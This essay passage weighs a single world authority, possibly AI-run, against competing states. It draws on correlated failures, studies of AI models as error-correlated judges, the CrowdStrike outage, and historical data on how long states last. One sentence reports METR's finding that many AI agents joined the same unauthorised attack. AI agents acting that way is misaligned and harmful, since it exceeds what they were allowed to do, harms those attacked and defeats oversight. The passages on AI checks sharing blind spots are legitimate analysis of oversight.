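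Entrepreneurs and scientists are harder to imitate, because they don't choose what to try at random. An inventor may spend ten years on an idea that almost everyone else dismisses, and so get much further from current practice than a series of small random changes would. Large firms are usually worse at this than the economy around them. A new venture inside a firm may threaten its main business, so managers have a reason to close it, and the firm can't give the founders a large stake without giving up much of what it hoped to gain. An AI-run singleton might avoid both problems if its parts shared its goals. It could also try many ideas at once and stop teams from unknowingly repeating each other's failed experiments.

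This is a fairly good case that a singleton could explore enough. The weak point is evaluation, since somebody has to decide which experiments deserve resources and which results count as success. If the evaluators all share one picture of the world, the explorers will look where the evaluators expect discoveries and measure what the evaluators consider important, so the results will seem to confirm that picture.

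Suppose an unusual idea has a 10 percent chance of convincing any one funder. If 20 funders judge it independently, the chance that at least one backs it is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent. If all 20 share assumptions and always make the same decision, the chance is still 10 percent.

A singleton that understood this could appoint evaluators with different standards, tell some teams to avoid every approach already tried, and pay for some work that its best judges considered hopeless. It might even fund some rejected proposals by lottery. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of funding each year, an idea resubmitted every year would have about a 40 percent chance of being tried within 50 years. Most of the money would go to bad ideas, but the selection wouldn't depend on anyone's judgement.

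The more independent the evaluators became, the more the singleton would resemble a decentralised world, and it might split if they began to pursue different goals. But if the centre kept making them agree, the singleton might lose the variety it wanted. It isn't clear that there is a stable position in between.

### A flaw that every copy shares

Evaluators with the same blind spot can all fail at once, which is called common-cause failure, and adding more of them does little to prevent it. Majority voting makes errors very rare when copies fail independently. But suppose a shared flaw makes every copy fail in 1 percent of cases, and each copy fails independently in 10 percent of the rest. Adding copies then brings the error rate of the vote closer to 1 percent, but never below it.

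| Copies voting | Majority wrong without the shared flaw | Majority wrong with the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | 10% | 10.9% |
| **3** | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| **7** | 0.27% | 1.3% |
| **11** | 0.03% | 1.03% |

No number of copies brings the last column below 1 percent, but a few different designs can do better. If three designs each had only one flaw, and each flaw struck independently in 1 percent of cases, at least two designs would fail together in about 3 of every 10,000 cases.

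The shared flaw also makes unanimous answers less reliable than majority votes in general, so a ruler would be wrong to feel safest when every adviser agrees. Suppose eleven copies answer a yes-or-no question. Their independent errors usually produce at least one dissenter, so all eleven are right together only about 31 percent of the time. The flaw makes them all wrong together 1 percent of the time. A unanimous answer is therefore wrong about 3 percent of the time, three times the error rate for all majority votes.

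### Twenty-seven programs for one job

Spare hardware works well because machines wear out at different times, but a design fault is in every copy from the start. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the versions vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently.

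Students at the University of Virginia wrote nine programs, and students at the University of California, Irvine, wrote 18. Each program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. After each program had passed 200 random tests, Knight and Leveson ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared the programs' answers with those of a heavily tested reference program. They estimated that a million cases might correspond to about 20 years of real use.

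Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right on more than 99 percent of tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the roughly 126 expected if their failures had been independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Students at both universities made the same mistakes. For example, four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles gives the same result as comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the limited precision of the program's arithmetic. About half of the faults involved more than one program. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had been hardest, their answers were surprisingly similar.

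Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of the method, and several of his former students criticized the experiment as a small class project with too little testing and no disciplined development process. In their own later study, six programs had 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical.

Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that two different faults can still make programs fail on the same input. Counting identical faults therefore does not test whether programs fail independently, and the UCLA team had not reported a statistical test of independence. The UCLA specification also ran to 64 pages and dictated many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A larger study led by David Eckhardt of NASA, *An experimental evaluation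 of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, used 20 programs and also rejected the hypothesis that they fail independently.

Knight and Leveson seem to be right here, partly because they claimed so little. They concluded only that independence failed for their particular problem, and they never said that voting was useless. On average, a single program failed about 700 times in a million tests, while three programs voting together failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, as the theory assumed, the observed failure counts imply that three voting together would have failed only about once.

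Testing can't always show whether failures are independent. In practice, American aviation regulators require critical systems to fail no more than once in a billion hours. At that rate, one system would run for about 114,000 years on average before failing. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that experiments can't establish independence at such low failure rates, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak to justify assuming it. A singleton would have the same problem with internal checks that had to prevent ruin for thousands of years.

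### Whether competing AI companies make independent models

An AI-run order would probably use AI systems to check each other. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's task to AI systems that write software. They tried 69 combinations of agent system, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. In the main run of a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same test 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if the programs had failed independently.

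Many of the failures came from one geometry mistake. The task asks whether a circle of a given size can contain three points. Programs from several companies' systems calculated the circle that passes through all three, but when the points form a long, thin triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, about a threefold improvement, compared with roughly seventeenfold for the students' programs.

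Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared many more models, including 71 on a set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong options at random. Coming from the same company added only 2.2 percentage points to this agreement, after allowing for the models' accuracy. On a second set of questions, with 349 models, it added 6.6 points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies.

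Researchers convert such overlap into an equivalent number of independent judges with the formula n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked AI models to choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing companies, were each right more than 90 percent of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to 3/(1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 independent judges. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave models a different task, judging how one sentence relates to another.

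| Panel | Models | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| **Three Gemini models from Google** (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.6 |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5** (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 1.4 |
| **Six leading models and five weaker open ones** (Hossain and colleagues) | 11 | 3.8 |
| **Nine models from seven families** (Kohli) | 9 | 2.2 |

As the number of judges grows, the formula's result approaches 1/ρ. The correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.39, so adding similar models would never make the panel equivalent to more than about 2.6 independent judges. Even when all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 percent of the time.

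On this evidence, leading models from competing companies are not much more independent than models from the same company. Using different models does help in some tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Voting among five solutions from different models achieved 44 percent of the improvement that independent failures would have given, compared with 24 percent for five solutions from one model. Changing the instructions made little difference. Failures overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest allowed number, and checks may matter most in unusual cases.

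*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports a similar failure in competition mathematics. Its system gave copies of one model different strategies, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, but the copies still shared errors. An institution that assigned one copy to argue for a policy and another to argue against it might not get two independent opinions either.

Weaker models can add independence because they make different mistakes, but they also make more mistakes. In Hossain and colleagues' main test, the panel of eleven was right 91.5 percent of the time by majority vote, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading models alone. On a second set of questions, about safety, the larger panel did better, scoring 71 percent to the smaller panel's 68. Someone choosing judges in advance therefore couldn't be sure which panel would do better on an unfamiliar problem.

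A majority vote can reject a correct answer that some voters gave. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4 percent of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3 percent, below the best single model's 90.5 percent. A singleton that always followed the majority would lose such answers unless it let dissenters run trials, as rival powers in effect do.

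These tests measure mistakes, and models that fail the same exam questions might still differ in loyalty. But METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that many AI agents had joined the same unauthorised attack. A singleton whose government and inspectors shared one AI design would be exposed to this kind of joint misbehaviour.

Rival states that used similar models would have some of the same weakness. A singleton could at least pay for models with deliberately different training, including some that no company could sell at a profit. It would still have to check whether those models fail in different ways, since having different makers or programming languages doesn't prove that they do.

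### One supplier for many rivals

Competing organisations can also share a flaw because they buy the same product. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its software on Microsoft Windows. The computers crashed, and many couldn't restart. Microsoft estimated the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines cancelled flights, hospitals postponed appointments, and banks, broadcasters and emergency call centres had trouble on the same day.

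These organisations had no common owner, and many were direct competitors. Each had a sensible reason to buy well-regarded security software. But the software had deep access to their computers and received updates automatically, so one company's mistake reached all of them at once. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer, because staff had to repair many machines by hand.

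The 8.5 million machines were less than 1 percent of all Windows computers. Windows machines with other security software kept working, as did Apple computers that used CrowdStrike's. The market therefore had a good deal of diversity overall, but not inside many of the organisations people most depended on.

If CrowdStrike had taken the simple precaution of first sending the update to a random 1 percent of the affected machines and waiting for trouble, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike later introduced staged releases like this. A singleton could require them everywhere, and could also require hospitals and airports to use different suppliers. But it might equally choose one supplier for the whole world, perhaps because a single system was easier to inspect.

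### A central body above competing units

An order might be able to combine central control with rivalry. In *A Brief Chat on World Government*, the transcript of an online conversation between two members of a discussion group, one speaker imagines a coordinating body above small states that compete fiercely, preferably only in economics, culture and sport. The central body could prevent wars and control the most dangerous technologies, while the states ran their own schools, courts and industries.

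If a mistake were confined to one region, this would restore most of the protections that Bostrom finds in a world of separate states. The regions couldn't invade each other, but the central body could intervene instead.

Competition between the regions would not correct the central body, which has no competitors. The speaker who proposes the arrangement expects any worldwide body to be badly designed for this reason. He thinks organisations without competitors decline until they are barely competent enough to survive, and that two crises at once may then destroy them.

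A reader replied that internal politics, rather than foreign competition, keeps the United States government stable. If so, elections and courts might keep a world body competent without any rival. The other speaker answered that without foreign rivals, the American states would have less reason to cooperate and might eventually separate. On that view, the regions under a world body might also leave it or fight over it.

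Someone also has to decide which problems count as worldwide threats. If the regions decide, one of them may treat a leaky virus laboratory as a local matter. If the central body decides, it can enlarge its role by declaring more problems worldwide, as Caplan expects an environmental agency to do.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied polycentric systems, in which many authorities of different sizes make decisions independently and often have overlapping responsibilities. Village irrigation groups, a valley council and a national water agency might all help manage the same river. If one fails, another may notice or take over part of its work.

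In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom described fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems that their users had managed successfully for generations, sometimes for centuries. The users made their own rules, watched each other and punished first offences lightly. In the larger systems, small groups belonged to bigger ones that handled wider problems. She found that one important condition was that outside governments did not challenge the users' right to make rules. In a Nova Scotia fishing community, for instance, local rules were fragile because Canadian federal officials did not recognise them.

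This supports leaving many decisions to people close to the problem, but most of her cases involved resources that people could observe and gradual damage. Villagers can notice a neighbour taking too much water in time to stop him, whereas a secret laboratory may cause irreversible harm before anyone outside knows about it.

Overlapping authorities also need different sources of information. If the village, the valley and the national agency all use the same faulty river model, all three may let people take too much water.

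### Checks that the centre can abolish

The right to make rules without permission from above is hard to reconcile with a singleton. Suppose a world constitution lets a supreme court cancel the government's orders. If the government can dismiss the judges at will, the court can block those orders only as long as the government tolerates it.

The threat of dismissal can weaken inspection even if the government never carries it out. Suppose 20 inspectors each have a 50 percent chance of spotting a serious fault. If they work independently and report what they find, the chance that nobody reports the fault is about 1 in a million. But if 5 percent of faults would embarrass the government, and every inspector keeps quiet about those because the government could abolish the inspectorate, at least 5 percent go unreported. These are also the cases where the government is most likely to be wrong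 about itself.

A check that lasts through one government may not last through the next. If each generation of leaders had a 5 percent chance of abolishing an independent court, the court's chance of surviving 20 generations would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Leaders planning something reckless would also have the strongest reason to abolish it.

If the government can neither dismiss the judges nor ignore them, it isn't supreme. Bostrom's definition requires the top agency to be able to prevent internal threats to its supremacy, and a court that could always block the government looks like such a threat. But one could count the government and the court together as the top agency. This singleton would act only when both agreed, so each part could stop errors the other made alone. Nobody could stop an error they both made, or prevent them from agreeing to scrap the arrangement.

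The founders might try to prevent that with AI systems that obeyed the constitution rather than any official. Final authority would then rest with those systems and with whoever could alter them. If nobody could alter them, any mistake in the constitution would become permanent, including one in the court's powers.

Regions could also restrain the centre without a legal right to do so, for example by withholding taxes, electricity or data. But machines that obey the centre would weaken these informal checks. An AI-run singleton would therefore need formal safeguards more than a human-run one, and its leaders would find those safeguards easier to override.

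A constitution could make a check, such as an independent court, hard to abolish without making it permanent, by requiring a long delay and the consent of many regions. Suppose the centre wants to abolish the court for a bad reason, and each of ten regions has a 30 percent chance of wrongly agreeing. If the regions decide independently and at least eight must consent, the centre succeeds only about 0.16 percent of the time. But if all ten follow the same AI adviser, and it has a 30 percent chance of recommending consent, the centre succeeds 30 percent of the time, as if there were only one region to persuade.

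## What empires, divided regions and autocracies show

Nobody has ever governed the whole world, but many smaller states have formed and ended. If states tend to weaken with age, a singleton might too.

### How the risk of ending changes with age

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) looked for such a tendency using survival analysis, which is also used to study human deaths and mechanical breakdowns. This method estimates the hazard rate at each age. If 100 states reached the age of 50 and 6 of them ended in the next ten years, the rate at that age is 6 percent per decade. Comparing the rates at different ages shows whether old states were in more danger than young ones. An average lifespan can't show this, because states could last 200 years on average whether their risk rose, fell or stayed the same with age.

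Scheffer and colleagues studied 324 premodern states, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse*. The states' risk of ending rose steeply over roughly the first two centuries and then levelled off. An earlier study had found the same risk at every age, but it covered only 42 ancient empires. Resilience's *States have a shelf life of about 200 years* (2024) reports that Scheffer's team also checked 291 polities in Seshat, a database of historical societies, and found a similar pattern. The check isn't fully independent, because Seshat was one of the sources for the main dataset, as its compiler notes (Kemp (2024), *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset*).

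The levelling matters to both sides of the debate. A state that survives its first two centuries need not become ever more fragile, and *The vulnerability of aging states* notes that some states lasted for millennia. But the risk stayed above its starting level. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state's yearly risk of ending rises evenly from 0.2 percent at its founding to 0.8 percent at age 200 and then stays there. About 20 percent of the states that reach 200 would also reach 400, compared with about 11 percent if the risk kept rising at the same pace. Even with the risk steady at 0.8 percent, a state that reaches 200 has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of lasting another thousand years.

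The rise in risk is also stronger evidence that states age than the levelling is that they stop ageing. The early loss of weak states, as with weak firms, can't raise the average risk, so at least some states probably did become more fragile. But it could make the average risk level off even if every surviving state was still getting weaker.

The way historians define states may explain part of the rise. To enter the dataset, a state needed institutions that did not depend on its ruler's charisma. A kingdom that fell apart when its founder died would often be missing, which would make young states look safer than they were. This bias probably affects the first few decades more than the second century.

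Scheffer and colleagues suggest several possible causes of ageing, including environmental damage, growing complexity, rising inequality and institutions that extract wealth from most people to benefit a few. A singleton could suffer from all of these. Tim Kohler, one of the researchers, says that droughts and other outside shocks are often just triggers, whose effect depends on a society's internal condition. Archaeologists have found a similar pattern among the Pueblo farmers of the American Southwest, who went through crises in about AD 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Resilience reports that each recovery was slower than the one before, which is a common sign that a complex system is losing resilience.

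Most of the states that aged had neighbours, so rivalry evidently doesn't stop every state from ageing. This fits Hanson's view that the parts of a competitive system decay while the system keeps adapting, but it doesn't show whether a state without neighbours would decay faster.

### What counted as an end

A state, like a singleton, can end without its society collapsing. Kemp defines a state as a set of central institutions that take resources from the people of a territory by force and impose rules on them. He counts a major change in a state's form, function or independence as its end. This includes Rome's change from a republic to an empire, although Roman roads and armies remained, and a coup that replaced one Chinese dynasty with another. Other entries are full collapses of political and economic life, and Kemp hopes to separate these from mere changes of ruler in later versions.

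The hazard rates therefore mostly measure how long an order keeps power, and are much weaker evidence of how long essential functions continue. Some collapses even left most people better off, because many premodern states were predatory. Resilience quotes one calculation that wealth inequality in the late western Roman Empire was three-quarters of the maximum possible.

A kingdom may fall while its neighbours carry on, so the lifespan of one state does not measure how durable a competitive order is. A fairer test would compare a region that usually had one ruler with a region that had many.

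### Unified China and divided Europe

Between AD 0 and 1800, a single authority ruled China for 1,008 years. After the western Roman Empire fell, nobody united a large part of Europe for more than a few decades, and by 1300 Europe had 114 independent states. Ko, Koyama and Sng (2018), in *Unified China and Divided Europe*, attribute much of the difference to where outside threats came from. China faced repeated attacks from the north by nomads of the Eurasian steppe, but little danger from other directions. The threats to Europe were less severe but came from several sides, including from Vikings, Arabs and Magyars.

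In their model, a continent is a line with an enemy at one end or at both. Each government chooses where to put its capital and how large an army to pay for. The army's strength falls with the square of the distance from the capital, and its cost rises with the square of its size.

In a simplified version, an army of size M costs M², and each half of the continent yields 3 units of tax. An army based in the middle loses 2 units of strength by the time it reaches either end. Stopping a strong enemy at one end takes 2 units of strength there, while stopping weaker enemies at both ends takes 1 unit at each.

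| | Two states | One empire |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong enemy at one end** | The exposed state must spend 4 but collects only 3 | Spends 4 and collects 6 |
| **Weaker enemies at both ends** | Each spends 1 and collects 3 | Must spend 9 but collects only 6 |

An empire facing a strong enemy on one frontier can put its capital nearby. China usually did this. Beijing or Chang'an, both in the north, was the capital for about 84 percent of the years of unified rule between 221 BC and 1911. If the empire faces enemies at both ends, it bases its army in the middle and needs 3 units for 1 to reach each frontier, whereas two states can each defend the end nearer to them.

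This advantage of division depends on how hard it is to project force over long distances. If the army lost only a quarter of a unit on the way, the empire could defend both ends with about 1.6 units, less than the two states' combined 2 units. Ko and colleagues expect that this loss was larger in premodern times than it is today. The overstretch that helped break up Rome is therefore weak evidence against a singleton with modern weapons.

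The example ignores what the two states spend on arming against each other. In the full model, this spending is wasted when there is no outside enemy. When there is one, the extra soldiers may protect more of the continent than an empire would, because an empire defends only as many people as it must to avoid a revolution. Ko and colleagues think the same difference could matter in rebellions and political collapses, which a singleton would still face.

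To test the theory, they used records of nomadic attacks on China for each decade from 220 BC to 1839. Each additional attack in a decade was associated with a 6 to 8 percentage point higher chance of a unified China in the long run, but a slightly lower chance in the same decade. They couldn't repeat the test for Europe because counts of states there exist only by century.

The model also predicts that an empire will tax its people less and that its population will grow faster in peacetime but fluctuate more. The tax records fit, since average taxes per person in 1750 were worth 58 grams of silver in Europe, about five times as much as in China. The population estimates fit too. China lost roughly 30 million people between 1223 and 1292, a period of Mongol invasions, and its population may have fallen by as much as a quarter when the Yuan dynasty collapsed in the following century. After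 the fall of Rome, Europe had only one major continent-wide population collapse, the Black Death. Historians also estimate that five Chinese wars before 1750 each killed more than five million people, compared with two European wars.

All these numbers are rough. A collapsing government loses track of its subjects, so some of the missing people may have been alive but uncounted. Official records imply that China's population fell from more than 50 million to 7 million after the Han dynasty, but a modern estimate puts the later population at 23 million.

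This is some of the best historical evidence that one authority makes disasters rarer but larger. The effect of unity is difficult to separate from that of geography, though. China was closer to the steppe, so it might have suffered bigger losses even if it had been divided. The model's prediction about population compares a unified continent under severe threat with a divided one under milder threats, so both unity and the level of threat differ. Division also did little against a shared disease, since the Black Death crossed Europe's borders easily.

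### Invention and war among rivals

Ko and colleagues suspect that population crashes also slowed China's technical progress. When knowledge exists mainly in people's heads, skills can be lost when those people die. An advanced singleton could guard against such losses fairly easily by storing its knowledge in many places.

In *A Culture of Growth* (2016), the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that political division made it harder for European rulers to suppress new ideas, because thinkers could move or publish abroad. For example, after the Roman Inquisition condemned Galileo in 1633, a publisher in the Dutch city of Leiden printed his last great work on physics. In Mokyr's view, Europe benefited from combining this division with a single community of scholars who exchanged letters across borders, so a new idea could reach readers far beyond its author's state.

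A singleton might try to reproduce this combination by giving its regions different censors and universities, but a thinker whom the top agency itself wanted to silence would have nowhere to go. In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues more broadly that Europe's failure to rebuild anything like the Roman Empire was essential to its later economic breakthrough, because lasting competition drove institutions and technology forward.

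Unified China was the world's most developed economy for much of history, which complicates any simple version of this argument. Rivalry also did Europeans great harm. Wars between settled states were more common in Europe than in China, and the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648 killed people on the scale of China's worst conflicts. Europe survived enough of these wars to benefit from the inventions that came with them, but rivals with nuclear weapons might not survive long enough to benefit.

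### Leaders who died in office

Both sides assume that a bad decision at the top of a government can do great harm. A leader's effect is hard to measure, however, because leaders often lose power when the economy is doing badly. Growth may change after a new leader arrives even if neither leader affected it.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. The timing of these deaths was essentially unrelated to the economy. For each country, they compared average growth in the five years before and after the death, excluding the year of the death.

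The changes in growth around leaders' deaths had a variance, a measure of spread, 31 percent higher than ordinary ups and downs would produce if leaders didn't matter. If successive leaders' abilities are unrelated, the estimated effect of a leader one standard deviation better than average, or better than about 84 percent of leaders, is σ√((J − 1)/T). Here σ is the usual yearly variation in growth, J is the ratio of the observed variance to the expected one, and T is the number of years on each side of the death. With σ = 6 percentage points, J = 1.312 and T = 5, the effect is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year.

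The effect was about 2.1 points among autocrats, and strongest for those who ruled without political parties or a legislature. The deaths of democratic leaders had no detectable effect. When Jones and Olken repeated the test as if each leader had died five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes in growth, which makes a fault in the method less likely.

If an autocrat lowers a country's growth by 2.1 percentage points a year, its economy after 20 years would be about a third smaller than under an average autocrat. The effects of good and bad leaders would largely cancel out across many independent countries, as gains and losses do among Sah's investment managers, but not in a singleton with an unchecked ruler. But the findings suggest that parties and legislatures can greatly reduce the effect of one person's judgement, and a singleton could have both.

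### Whether autocracy is a gamble

Economic growth varies more under autocracy than under democracy, though it is not reliably faster or slower. Millemaci (2025), in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term*, calls this pattern the "autocratic gamble" and ranks it among the most firmly established facts in research on the subject. A common explanation is that autocracies sometimes get a brilliant ruler and sometimes a terrible one.

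William Easterly, an economist at New York University, doubts this explanation. If it were right, growth would differ much more between autocrats than during any one autocrat's rule. In *Benevolent Autocrats* (2011), he used records from 150 countries between 1858 and 2004 and found that growth under the same leader typically varied by 6.3 percentage points from year to year in autocracies and 4.0 in democracies. Differences between leaders accounted for 45 percent of the variation in autocracies and 55 percent in democracies.

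Even these shares overstate leaders' influence. If growth varies randomly by 5 points a year, averages over four-year terms will vary by 5/√4, or 2.5 points, even if every leader is identical. In Jones and Olken's data, autocrats' averages varied by 3.3 points, and Easterly's simulations with no leader effects produced 2.9. But when he used only the 75 countries with continuous records from 1962 to 1999, the actual figure was 6.5 and the simulated one was 3.5, so his conclusion depends a good deal on which countries he includes.

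Easterly thinks the facts better fit the idea that democracies absorb outside shocks well, for example by adapting to a fall in the price of an export. This would be more directly relevant to resilience than the quality of individual rulers. But autocracies also tend to be poorer, more dependent on commodities and more prone to war. Once he allows for these differences, autocracy no longer reliably predicts more variable growth.

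Easterly accepts that leaders have some effect, and considers Jones and Olken's study the most rigorous evidence for the opposing view. But he argues that the effects they found are too small and temporary to explain long booms under autocrats. As *Leader Value Added* points out, the study also can't show how much any particular leader contributed. In *Shrinking dictators*, Easterly and Pennings find that average growth during a leader's time in office is mostly uninformative about that contribution. For example, China's growth averaged 1.7 percent a year under Mao and 5.9 percent after his death, but the averages alone don't show how much of the difference was due to Mao, so evidence about particular decisions is more useful.

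### The Great Leap famine

In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to industrialise China within a few years. The government merged farms into huge communes and moved millions of farmers into construction and backyard steelmaking. Local officials, under pressure to report success, claimed enormous harvests, and the state took grain based on those claims. It was still exporting grain in 1959 while villagers starved. Most estimates of the famine's death toll range from about 15 million to 45 million.

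Mao did receive warnings. In the summer of 1959 his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, wrote him a letter criticising the campaign. Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of supposed rightists, which made officials even more afraid to report hunger. The difficulty of collecting local facts, which Hayek described, was therefore only part of the problem.

The policy changed mainly because the disaster became too large to deny. By late 1960 China's leaders knew of mass deaths in places such as Xinyang, in Henan province. They allowed private plots again, moved control of farming from the communes to smaller groups and began sending some 20 million people from the cities back to the countryside. In 1961 they started importing large amounts of grain, mainly from Canada and Australia. Collective farming continued until after Mao died in 1976, when his successors returned control of most farming to households.

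China had many rivals, but they did little to correct the Great Leap Forward while it was happening. Nobody invaded, few people could leave, and censorship hid the scale of the famine. Rivalry may have made matters worse, since Mao wanted to overtake Britain in steel production. But the division into separate countries did contain the damage, because farmers in Canada and Australia had not followed the same policy and had grain to sell. A singleton that ordered a Great Leap everywhere would have had no foreign harvest to buy.

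The economist Amartya Sen credits India's elections and free press with preventing a famine on the scale of China's since independence. But in *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and Jean Drèze argued that India's ordinary death rate was enough above China's to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's famine had. Internal checks like elections and a free press may be better at preventing a sudden disaster than at ending a long-running one.

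### What history leaves out

No state in these studies was a singleton. Even unified China had rivals on the steppe to its north. Kemp excluded Rapa Nui (Easter Island), one of the most isolated societies in history, and 29 other polities because their statehood or dates were too uncertain.

Removing a state's neighbours could raise or lower its risk of ending. Suppose foreign conquest accounts for half of the 0.8 percent yearly risk in the earlier example. Without it, a state that had lasted 200 years would have a 45 percent chance of reaching 400, up from 20 percent. But if fear of conquest had also restrained its rulers, as Hanson expects, the remaining risk might rise enough to cancel the gain. The dataset doesn't yet record why each state ended, so it can't show whether the overall risk would rise or fall.

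Every ruler in the record also aged and died. If AI removed this and other old causes of instability, as Forethought expects, past hazard rates would be a poor guide. But for an institution to be likely to last a million years, its yearly risk of ending would have to be more than ten thousand times lower than 0.8 percent. Some bad policies have also ended because a ruler died, which couldn't happen under an immortal ruler.

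History may also make competitive orders look safer than they now are. When the western Roman Empire fell, farmers in China did not depend on it for fuel, fertiliser or spare parts. Modern states are much more closely connected, and Kemp and his colleagues, quoted in Resilience, warn that instability in a superpower such as the United States could spread across borders.

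## The odds of total failure under one authority and under many

No singleton has existed, so we can't estimate a hazard rate for one from history. A small model with illustrative numbers can still show what the comparison with a competitive order depends on. Total failure here means that essential functions have stopped everywhere and no society is left that could restore them. The collapse of a government doesn't count if essential services such as hospitals keep running.

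### One order against ten

Suppose a singleton has a 0.1 percent chance of total failure each year. Its chance of lasting 1,000 years is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

Suppose ten rivals each have a 10 percent chance of failing in any decade, about ten times the singleton's risk. If their failures are independent, the chance that all ten fail in the same decade is 0.1¹⁰, or one in ten billion. If survivors always rebuild those that failed before the next decade begins, the chance of total failure over 1,000 years is about one in 100 million.

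A shared risk removes almost all of this advantage. Suppose each decade also brings a 1 percent chance of a shock that destroys every rival, such as a war fought with engineered plagues. The rivals' chance of lasting 1,000 years falls to 0.99¹⁰⁰, which is also about 37 percent.

| Number of rivals | Chance of lasting 1,000 years without the shared shock | With the shared shock |
|---|---|---|
| **2** | 37% | 13% |
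| **3** | 90% | 33% |
| **5** | 99.9% | 37% |
| **10** | More than 99.999% | 37% |

Once the rivals share this risk, doubling their number from five to ten barely improves their chance of survival, while halving the risk would raise it from 37 to 61 percent. In *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, Sandberg and Armstrong (2012) make the same point about backups of anything valuable.

The hazard rates of independent dangers to the same thing add, as *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) explains for hard drives. A singleton's rate of total failure is therefore the rate of outside shocks plus the rate of its own fatal mistakes. A competitive world's rate is the rate of outside shocks plus the rate of disasters the rivals bring on each other, plus a tiny amount for separate collapses that happen to coincide. Outside shocks cancel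 out of the comparison unless one order handles them better.

Natural shocks are probably a small part of either total. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) cites an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance each year of producing an existential catastrophe. Even that upper bound is about 870 times smaller than the singleton's 0.1 percent. If the true rates are anywhere near those in the model, people cause nearly all of the danger, and the comparison depends mainly on whether one authority is more likely to cause total failure than rivals are between them.

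### When rivals endanger each other

Adding rivals raises the odds of total failure if each can destroy all the others. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, gives civilisation's chance of lasting y years as (1 − P)^(Ey), where E is the number of people or states able to end it and P is each one's yearly chance of doing so. If P is 0.01 percent, the chance of lasting 1,000 years is 90 percent with one such state, 37 percent with ten and 14 percent with twenty.

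Sotos puts E at about 2 today, counting the leaders of the United States and Russia, but thinks biotechnology could raise it enormously. To estimate roughly how many people could use a future genetic weapon, he counted about 180,000 scientists who had each published at least five papers on genetic techniques in eight years. Even if each had only a 1 in 100 million chance per year of using it, civilisation would have a 50% chance of ending within about 390 years. He assumes the weapon never fails, which is pessimistic, though he notes that good defences would reduce E. A singleton would have as many scientists, so it would be safer only if it controlled the weapon or built the defences.

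Jebari and Adler (2025), in *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, argue that world governance would lower the danger by ending military competition between great powers. Their examples include the Soviet biological weapons programme, which could produce up to 90 tons of smallpox and accidentally released anthrax in 1979. They also cite Carl Sagan's warning that without trusted global institutions, a system for deflecting asteroids could increase the risk of extinction. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that world government would help enough. The United States has about 4 percent of the world's people, so he reckons a world government would have only about 20 times as much reason as the United States to protect humanity. Jebari and Adler reply that the main benefit would come from removing the rivalry.

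A singleton has an advantage against dangers that rivals create for each other, but Jebari and Adler don't estimate how large it is. Their term "world governance" also covers a close union of states, which might provide some of the benefit without a singleton.

### When survivors rebuild the fallen

The figure of one in ten billion is misleading if fallen rivals are never replaced. In that case, the singleton would do far better. The chance that even one of the ten rivals lasted 1,000 years would be about 1 in 3,800, and there would be an even chance that all ten were gone within about 260 years.

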